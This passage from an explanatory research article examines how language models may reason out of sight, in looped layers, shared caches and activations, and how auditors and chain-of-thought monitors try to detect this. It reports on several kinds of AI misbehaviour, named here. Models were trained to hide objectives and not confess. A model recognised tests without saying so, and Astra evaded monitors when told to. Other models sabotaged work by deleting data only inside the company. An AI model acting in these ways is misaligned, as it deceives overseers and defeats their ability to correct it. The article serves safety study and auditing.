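| Persistent unreadable memory | Stored activations that later queries read and update | No bound from $L$, $T$ and $D$ |

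A recurrent network with 100 layers that processes 100,000 tokens has a serial path of about 100,100 stages, while a transformer with the same number of layers has a path of 100. In continuous latent reasoning, the model feeds its last hidden vector back into the first layer instead of choosing a token. If people can't read these vectors, 1,000 such steps make the unreadable chain of computation 1,000 times as long as in a single pass. With persistent memory, each query can continue where an earlier one stopped, so the chain can grow for as long as the model is in use.

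Some recurrent layers are less deep than they look. Redwood Research rates delta-rule layers as only moderately deeper than attention, because an equivalent parallel calculation exists, but rates layers that train an inner model by backpropagation while processing input as potentially much deeper.

The results also depend on what counts as readable. Redwood Research counts a token as readable if the model first learned its meaning from ordinary text or other human-readable material, even if later training makes the chain of thought hard to understand. This definition lets researchers calculate the depth before training, but a model with low depth could still write nonsense.

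### Recurrent depth

A transformer can also become deeper without more weights if it runs some of its layers several times before it writes a token. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built a language model of this kind, called Huginn, with 3.5 billion weights. Two layers first turn the input into vectors $e$. A core of four layers then updates a hidden state $s$, which starts out random:

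$$s_i = R(e, s_{i-1})$$

After the last loop, two more layers predict the next token from the state. With 32 loops, the eight layers perform 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers of computation. Geiping and colleagues varied the number of loops at random during training, averaging 32, so that the model would work with different amounts of computation.

"Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning" explains the design of its recurrent core by comparing it with gradient descent. An optimizer needs its current candidate and the data at every step, and the core likewise receives the previous hidden state $s_{i-1}$ and the embedded input $e$ at every iteration. Huang and colleagues prove that, for linear regression, a looped attention layer can learn through training to use repeated gradient steps. Optimization that would otherwise need written steps can then happen in the activations.

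Extra loops helped Huginn more on some tasks than on others. The table shows its accuracy on hard science questions (ARC-Challenge), choosing a plausible continuation of a text (HellaSwag), and easier science questions (SciQ).

| Loops | Layers in effect | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20 | 23.0% | 36.1% | 84.8% |
| 8 | 36 | 32.5% | 45.1% | 91.5% |
| 16 | 68 | 34.4% | 48.7% | 93.6% |
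| 32 | 132 | 38.2% | 65.2% | 93.5% |

On school mathematics problems, the model scored 34.8% with 32 loops and 0% with one loop. This comparison isn't a fair test of looping, because the model had rarely trained with so few loops. Geiping and colleagues also trained a version that always ran the core once. After training on the same amount of text, that version scored 1.8% and the looped model scored 9.0%. But the looped model used far more computation per token, so this result doesn't show that loops are better than extra layers.

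Ouyang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Loopback Transformer*, compared looped and standard models that run the same number of layers. The looped models had 40% to 75% as many weights but predicted text better, at sizes up to 3 billion weights. The researchers also changed how the model combines the results of different loops, which accounts for part of the gain. Still, needing fewer weights gives companies a practical reason to use loops.

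None of this shows that Huginn's core is an optimizer. Its predictions usually settle after a number of loops, and the model can stop when another loop hardly changes them. On average, it ran 3.5 more loops before stopping on multiple-choice questions about moral scenarios than on high-school mathematics. But many repeated operations settle. If you keep halving a number and adding 1, you always end up near 2. One could call this gradient descent on the squared distance from 2, but only by choosing the loss to fit, as in the proofs about implicit weight patches. Geiping and colleagues saw some hidden states orbit when the prompt required numerical reasoning. To show that the loops optimize something, researchers would need to identify what the state represents and what measure improves from one loop to the next.

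### What OpenAI has disclosed about GPT-6 Astra

Recurrent depth became a public controversy in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The technology publication The Information had reported that the model uses the technique. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026) describes safety experts' worry that more of the model's reasoning would happen where people can't read it.

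Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called the reporting confused. In a statement reproduced in *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, he wrote that the depth of the computation graph for OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, "is within a factor of two of GPT-4".

The statement doesn't specify whether Astra loops its layers, how OpenAI measures depth, or whether the figure applies to one token or to a whole response. OpenAI never published GPT-4's number of layers, so outsiders can't turn the ratio into an absolute figure. The statement also predates GPT-6.2 Astra, so it can't establish how deep that model is.

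If Astra uses loops, it probably uses only a few. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* gives a guess of three or four, assuming that a single pass through the model is somewhat shallower than one through GPT-4. According to an AI-written literature summary in the same post, the larger looped models that researchers have described use two to four loops, and Huginn's average of 32 remains the highest at its scale.

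Raschka thinks The Information may have misunderstood the method and points out that looping doesn't by itself suppress written reasoning. A larger model also does more hidden computation per token. On this view, running 60 layers twice is no more worrying than running 120 layers once.

But a company may be able to add loops to a finished model, though it can't add layers. Huginn can run 64 loops, twice its training average. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, therefore asked OpenAI whether Astra's depth is a setting it could easily increase. Pachocki's statement would be true whether or not it is.

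### Tests of Astra's unwritten reasoning

Outside researchers can measure what Astra does without a chain of thought, even if they can't inspect its architecture. One measure is the time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half of the time. According to Subramani, earlier models had horizons of two or three minutes without written reasoning.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports results on 37 benchmarks. Astra answered at least 98% of questions correctly on ten of them, which left too few hard tasks for a good estimate. The data alone gave a horizon of 150 minutes. The researchers then added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, assumed that Astra would fail all of them, and got about 19 minutes. Both figures are far above those for earlier models, but the estimate depends heavily on the assumed failures.

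Subramani wrote 24 new prompts, most of which require several facts in sequence, and ran them on Astra and on GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. The prompts included an instruction to answer immediately, and OpenAI's interface showed no reasoning tokens. In one group of questions, the answer is a chemical element. To find it, the model must identify a city's international airport, recall the inventor it is named after, count the letters in the inventor's surname, and match that number to an element. Longer versions of the question describe the city indirectly.

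| The question starts from | Added step | Astra | Sol | Runs per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | None | 100% | 30% | 20 |
| The Danube | Find the capital furthest downstream | 70% | 0% | 50 |
| Ulm | Find the longest river through the city | 62% | 4% | 50 |
| Einstein's birthplace | Find the city | 20% | 0% | 20 |

Astra did at least as well as Sol on every prompt. Subramani estimates that Astra can handle four or five steps when some of the facts are fairly rare, compared with two or three for Sol. Both models scored zero on a coded message.

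These tests were small and informal. A model might also skip some steps, because few airports are named after inventors, but Astra's declining accuracy in the longer versions suggests that the added steps matter. The comparison with Sol is harder to interpret because Astra may simply recall facts more reliably, and that advantage compounds with each step. A model that gets each of five steps right 95% of the time completes 77% of chains, while one that gets each step right 70% of the time completes 17%.

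LatentMathBench uses random arithmetic, so it depends less on knowledge. Each problem gives values for four variables and then lists lines that change them. If $a = 8$ and $d = 3$, for example, the line $b = a - d$ sets $b$ to 5, and later lines may use the new value. The model has to give one variable's final value without writing any intermediate results. In the first version of the test, the chain length at which Astra succeeded half the time was about four times Sol's and seven times GPT-4's.

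Some of this advantage came from shortcuts. In some long problems, Astra could predict the result from statistical regularities without doing every step. New versions of the problems made this harder by using only swaps, or only addition, subtraction and a bitwise operation. All the models did worse on these, but Astra still led by a factor of about three. Even these versions don't measure serial depth precisely, because a model can combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so work through 16 swaps in four rounds.

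Subramani reports that OpenAI attributes Astra's unwritten reasoning to greater intelligence, not to recurrence or to training against the chain of thought. Subramani finds this unsatisfying because it doesn't identify a mechanism. One possible mechanism is that loops give the model several chances to look up facts. Suppose an ordinary transformer identifies the city a question refers to at layer 40, but the weights that link the city to its airport are in layer 20. The model can't go back to those weights within the same pass, but a looped model reaches layer 20 again on its next loop. A looped model could therefore chain together many more facts than an ordinary model of equal depth. This would explain the results, but so would better training, and no one has tested the mechanism in Astra.

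### Shared caches and hidden depth

Loops could also increase hidden depth by much more than the number of loops suggests, depending on how the model stores its keys and values. Normally each loop has its own cache, so the first loop on a new token can read only what the first loop produced for earlier tokens. The longest chain of hidden computation is then the loops on a single token, however long the text is.

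*LoopCoder-v2* (2026) notes that the memory needed for separate caches grows in proportion to the number of loops, which can make a model impractical on small devices. Geiping and colleagues found that Huginn can share caches between loops instead. With room for 16 loops, the 17th overwrites what the first stored, the 18th overwrites what the second stored, and so on. Even with room for only four, the model's score on a conversation benchmark didn't fall.

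When loops share cache space, a new token's early loops can read what later loops stored for previous tokens. Suppose a model runs 32 loops per token but its cache has room for only 16. The second token's first loop reads what the 17th loop stored for the first token. The second token's 17th loop builds on that, and the third token's first loop can read the result. Each token adds 16 loops to the chain, so after 1,000 tokens a calculation could be about 16,000 loops deep, although no token went through more than 32. The tokens themselves could be meaningless filler, because the calculation passes through the cache.

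This argument is also about capacity. A model would have to learn to continue one calculation across many tokens, and Huginn wasn't trained to share its caches. LatentMathBench allows such a calculation, because a model can update the variables as it reads each line. Subramani's questions usually put the first fact to look up near the end, which leaves few tokens for such a chain. Sharing caches across loops could therefore explain Astra's longer chains on LatentMathBench, but so could parallel shortcuts. Pachocki's statement doesn't mention caches, and nobody outside OpenAI knows whether Astra shares them.

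## What each location means for detection and oversight

The location of an optimization process matters for oversight even when it doesn't change the answer. Anyone with the transcript can look for a calculation that passes through written text, but only someone running the model can look for one that passes through cached activations, and they need special tools to interpret the activations.

Suppose a shopping assistant steers customers towards one brand. Its operator may have asked for this in the prompt, or training may have built the preference into the weights. Someone could also be adding a vector to the activations at every token. Customers might get the same recommendations in all three cases, but an investigator would have to look in a different place for each.

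| | Weights | Activations | Context |
|---|---|---|---|
| When people can inspect it | At any time, even before the first use | During a run, or later if someone saved them | As the text arrives, or later from logs |
| Who can read it | Anyone with the weights, though few can interpret them | Whoever runs the model, with the right tools | Whoever can see the whole prompt and the written reasoning |
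| How long it lasts | Through every conversation, in every copy | Usually for one conversation | Until someone deletes the text |
| How to remove it | Retrain or edit the model and replace every copy | End the run and discard saved states | Delete the text and anything based on it |

Deleting an instruction from the context doesn't always remove its effects. The model may already have written a plan based on it, and cached keys and values may still reflect it. Ending a run clears the activations, but the same weights and prompt will produce them again. Weights last longest, and once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't correct their copies.

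### Reading and auditing weights

Weights look like the best place to catch a dangerous inner optimizer, because researchers can study them before anyone uses the model. But the language models they can read this way are still very small. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, split each weight matrix of a language model into rank-one pieces:

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^{T}$$

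Each piece responds to one direction in its input, $v_c$, and writes to one direction in its output, $u_c$. The method looks for a set of pieces where only a few matter for any given input. To check that the others don't matter, it removes them in the combinations that damage the output most. The researchers used the pieces to trace how the model closes brackets and chooses between words such as "his" and "her". They also rewrote by hand the part of the model that predicts emotions.

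This model has four layers and 67 million weights, while Kimi K3 has about 40,000 times as many weights. The method also has to run the model on text to identify which pieces matter, so it could miss a piece that acts only in situations the text doesn't cover.

Most audits of larger models test whether investigators can find something that training has put in the weights, without trying to read the weights themselves. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku the objective of doing whatever gets high scores from reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, even when users wouldn't want it. They first trained it on invented documents describing 52 biases of reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it further, rewarding it for exploiting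 47 of these biases and for keeping quiet about the objective.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing any of this. The three teams that had the model and its training data found the objective, while the team that could only chat with the model didn't. All three successful teams found the documents about the biases, so the data contributed a lot to their success. A real objective might not be described anywhere in the training data.

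In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test with an AI agent as the investigator. They made 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as opposing AI regulation, and trained the models not to confess. An audit succeeded if any of the agent's ten guesses was right. Audits using ordinary chat succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool, which had the model continue many different texts outside the chat format, raised this to 58.0%. Two common ways of reading activations, sparse autoencoders and the logit lens, helped little with any type of model.

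The success rate also depended on whether the behaviour got into the weights through training on documents that described it or on example conversations. For document-trained models with the weaker training against confession, the best tool succeeded 86.6% of the time. For models trained on conversations, its gains were modest and largely disappeared when the training against confession was stronger. A failed audit is therefore weak evidence that a behaviour is absent, since the same behaviour can be much harder to find after a different kind of training.

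Chat-based audits have another weakness, which is that the investigator may never try the prompt that triggers the behaviour. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, avoid the need for a trigger by testing how easily a model learns the behaviour. They fine-tune it briefly on blatant examples, updating only a random fraction $p$ of the trainable numbers, and compare the result with updating all of them:

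$$R = \frac{\text{behaviour score after training a fraction } p}{\text{behaviour score after training everything}}$$

If the scores are 32 and 50, for example, $R$ is 0.64. The idea is that a model needs fewer changes to show a behaviour it already has. An earlier search had found prompts that make Qwen3.6-35B-A3B claim to have run code it never ran, but none that make it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. When Kane and colleagues trained 5% of the numbers, $R$ was 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0.00 for the other two behaviours. The method also distinguished seven AuditBench models from the model they were made from.

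An auditor still has to guess the behaviour to write the examples, though guessing a related behaviour was enough for the AuditBench models. The fraction of the numbers trained also matters, because training too few or too many hides the difference. Kane and colleagues haven't compared the method with others in a realistic audit. Even when a model learns a behaviour quickly, an auditor can't tell from that whether the behaviour comes from a stored habit or an inner optimizer.

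### Putting activations into words

A probe works well when researchers know what to look for. In the Sokoban network, they knew that a plan would involve squares and directions, and they could read the plan and change it. A language model might be planning almost anything, so a tool that doesn't require a list of candidates would help.

Natural language autoencoders are an attempt at such a tool. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two models, both starting as copies of the one they want to study. One receives an activation vector $h$ and writes a description of it. The other reads the description and produces its best reconstruction, $\hat h$. Training rewards small errors, and the researchers report quality as

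$$1 - \frac{\text{average of }\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{\text{average of }\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. Always guessing the average would score 0, and a perfect reconstruction would score 1. The finished tools scored 0.6 to 0.8, so the descriptions miss a good deal, and a plan could be in the missing part.

This training doesn't require the descriptions to be true, and they often contain invented details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the text never mentions. Broad themes are more reliable than details, especially themes that recur at several neighbouring tokens.

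The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the couplet about the carrot and the rabbit. Descriptions of the newline token suggested a plan to end with "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "habit" to "house" in the description, turned both versions back into vectors, and added the difference to the model's activations. At a high enough strength, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, but the intervention worked only about half the time. The descriptions evidently capture something the model uses, but not the whole plan.

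The tool can also detect things that the model doesn't write down. On 16 safety and capability evaluations, the researchers looked for descriptions suggesting that Opus 4.6 had recognized a test. Such descriptions appeared in more than 5% of transcripts on ten evaluations, and on seven of these the model never mentioned a test. In ordinary coding conversations, the rate was 4%. But reading activations doesn't replace reading the text. On one evaluation, the researchers learned more from the text than from the activations, partly because they had sampled only 50 tokens from each long response.

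Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also had AI agents audit a model that had the objective Marks and colleagues designed. With this tool, the agents could identify the cause of the model's behaviour without seeing its training data, which no earlier tool had reliably allowed. But it worked only with activations from just before the middle of the network. Two thirds of the way through, its descriptions mentioned particular biases but not reward models, so an auditor who looked only there could have missed the objective.

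### Intermediate states of looped and latent models

Models that loop their layers can have intermediate states that are easier to read than those of ordinary transformers. The last layers of Huginn, one such model, learned to turn the hidden state into a prediction after any number of loops, so a researcher can stop the model at any loop and see what it would have answered.

*Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (Cui and Ye, 2026) did this for 260 questions with four possible answers each. When asked what starfish are, given that they aren't fish, the model first favoured "fish" and later switched to the correct answer, "echinoderm". The model switched in 32% of cases, and 52% of those switches ended on the correct answer. It also took longer to settle on an answer when the wrong ones were plausible.

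A simpler process could produce the pattern that Cui and Ye call search and backtracking. If word associations affect the probabilities in early loops and factual knowledge affects them in later ones, the leading answer will sometimes change without the model comparing alternatives. The question also supplies all four candidates, so the model doesn't have to generate any. To show that it searches, researchers would need to find where it evaluates each candidate and change the result by intervening there.

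Huginn is also unusual. Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, read eight looped models after every loop. In six of them, the first loop settled 76% to 89% of the tokens in an answer. In Huginn it settled only 33%, and reaching 90% took 8 to 11 loops. The loops behaved almost the same way on harder mathematics problems. These results suggest that most current looped models don't reason for long about each token. But the later loops still changed the probabilities and might also prepare information for later tokens.

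In continuous latent reasoning, hidden vectors replace the written reasoning steps. Earlier work argued that one such design, Coconut, explores many branches of a logic puzzle in parallel. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) tested small models of Coconut and of a second design, CODI. On two sets of logic puzzles, the models almost always gave the same answers with all the hidden reasoning steps removed. Any search on these puzzles must therefore have been unnecessary or have happened while the models read the question.

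On arithmetic problems, the models did need the hidden steps. In a problem about the total time spent on three crosswords at 10 minutes each and eight sudokus at 5 minutes each, the hidden vectors contained 30, then 40, then the total of 70. For correctly answered problems, Dilgren and Wiegreffe could recover an expected solution 65% to 93% of the time, depending on the model. With a second method, which doesn't need the solution in advance, they found a verified line of reasoning for most correct answers but only a minority of wrong ones. This limits the method's use for oversight, because people most need an explanation when the model is wrong. These models had learned from written solutions, which may be why their hidden steps are so orderly.

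### Monitoring what a model writes

Reading the context requires no decoding, and a second model can check far more text than people could. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, called the opportunity to monitor models this way "new and fragile". There is reason for optimism because long serial calculations have to pass through the text. But a chain of thought can be easy to follow and still omit reasoning that the answer needs, so *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) separates legibility, whether a reader can follow the text, from coverage, whether the text contains that reasoning.

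GPT-6 Astra is the clearest recent example of a decline in monitorability. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol because its chain of thought is less likely to contain incriminating information. OpenAI called this a "substantial decrease", which held at most output lengths, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. OpenAI's tests also found that Astra can sometimes escape detection when instructed to. Astra is also better at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought, scoring 60.9% compared with Sol's 16.1%, according to Forkast.

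OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides messages in innocent-looking text, and it suggests that the risk may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. It is uncertain why some of Astra's reasoning is missing from its text. Redwood Research considers the public evidence consistent with Astra doing more reasoning in its activations, but Astra might also just write more selectively. A change in training might restore reasoning that Astra leaves out selectively, but reading the text won't recover reasoning that has moved into the activations.

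Lower monitorability also makes apparent safety improvements harder to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. OpenAI takes this as a sign of better alignment, and it may be right, but if the flags depended partly on the chain of thought, some of the drop could be because Astra wrote less there that a monitor would flag. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) now warns that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

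A monitor that reads text therefore needs to be supplemented with tests of what a model can do without writing out its reasoning. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) proposes testing whether a model could cause a catastrophe through single forward passes. The estimates of Astra's time horizon without written reasoning are also relevant, but they differ too much to set a useful limit.

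### One behaviour in two places

Since the same behaviour can come from weights or context, checking only one can miss it. For example, a company could use context distillation to train its shopping assistant to behave as if a prompt favouring one brand were always present, and then delete the prompt. An auditor who read every prompt would find no sign of the bias. Skianis and Likas showed that frontier models can write small tasks directly into another model's weights, so the transfer doesn't require training.

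An auditor could approve the weights before release and never see the prompt that an operator adds later. Checking that the weights file hasn't changed wouldn't reveal the prompt, because a prompt doesn't alter the file.

The reward-model experiment shows how weights and context can combine to produce a behaviour. Marks and colleagues gave their model several news articles, one of which reported a newly discovered bias of reward models towards blocks of computer code. When asked about a different article, on solar panels, the model put part of its answer in a code block for no good reason. The article about the bias hadn't told the model to act on it. The weights contained a tendency to please reward models, but this bias had never come up in training. An audit of the weights alone or the prompt alone could easily have missed the behaviour.

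The distinction between weights and context matters for oversight, even though the theorem about implicit weight patches turns a prompt into an exactly equivalent change of weights. A real change of weights stays after the conversation ends and affects every other user, while an implicit patch is never stored, so an audit before release can't find it.

A fixed edit that stays in the weights may have the same effect as a prompt on the tested questions but a different effect on other inputs, as happened with the frontier models' edits when the wording changed, so two systems that pass the same behavioural test can still need separate audits.

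The shopping assistant's auditor should test the weights with the prompts, tools and stored memories that the company will use, and keep a record of them. They should also test the assistant again without the prompt. If it still favours the brand, the preference is at least partly in the weights.

### From an optimizer to a goal

Finding an inner optimizer would not by itself show that a model is dangerous. Suppose a network fits a line to the examples in its prompt by reducing the squared error. The examples are fixed once the network has read them, so it can only lower the error by changing the slope of the line. Deceiving a user or copying files would not help. A more powerful version of the process would find the best slope faster, but it could not lower the error any further. The built-in optimizers of MesaNet and the delta-rule layers are similar, since they only reduce errors in retrieving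 one vector with another.

A planner's candidates are actions, and it judges them by what they would bring about. This is much closer to having a goal in the world, although the world may be as small as a Sokoban level. To call a network a dangerous optimizer, researchers need evidence that it optimizes, evidence of what it optimizes for, and evidence that this objective stays the same in new situations. They can have one of these without the others:

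| System | Evidence of an optimization process | Evidence about the objective | Evidence that the objective is stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear attention layer trained on regression | Strong, from the weights themselves | Squared error on the examples in the prompt | The weights fix the error measure for every prompt |
| Sokoban network | Strong, from its plan-extending kernels | Routes that bring boxes to targets | Little outside Sokoban |
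| Marks and colleagues' reward-pleasing model | None so far | Behaviour that favours whatever reward models supposedly like | It exploits biases that training never rewarded |

The reward-pleasing model would be the most worrying of the three if someone deployed it, even though no one has found an optimizer inside it. Marks and colleagues define an objective by consistent behaviour across many settings, so by their definition a model can have one without running any search. This model would pass a test that looked only for search.

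A network with a harmless inner loss can still be harmful, because it could also have learned to plan towards a harmful goal. For example, one part of a model might fit a user's earlier replies and predict how the user will react to a message. Another part might use these predictions to choose what to write, guided by a preference for certain reactions that the model acquired in training. The first part only reduces prediction error, but it makes the model better at manipulating the user if the preference favours manipulation.

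This reply is right about what is possible, and the Sokoban network shows that training can produce a planner with a partly explicit objective. There is still no example of the full combination in a language model. The best-documented plan in a language model's activations concerns the last word of a line of verse, and no experiment has traced a choice between plans to a lasting goal. Researchers who find a fitting process should therefore determine which parts of the network use its output, and for what.

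Objectives can also come from the context and may disappear when it is removed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number while its system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number, but without the formula it always gave an odd one. When they altered the activations so that their description said "penalty" instead of "reward", odd numbers became more common, so the description had evidently captured information that affected the choice. However, the model's behaviour on this prompt was brittle, and following a reward formula in one prompt is little evidence of a lasting desire for reward.

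Removing the formula is an easy test because the researchers knew what to remove. An objective in the weights can also depend on circumstances that an auditor doesn't think to vary. Anthropic trained three versions of an internal model to sabotage its work, for example by deleting data. These models did so when used inside the company but generally not elsewhere. An auditor who tested them only with ordinary customers' requests could have concluded that they were safe.
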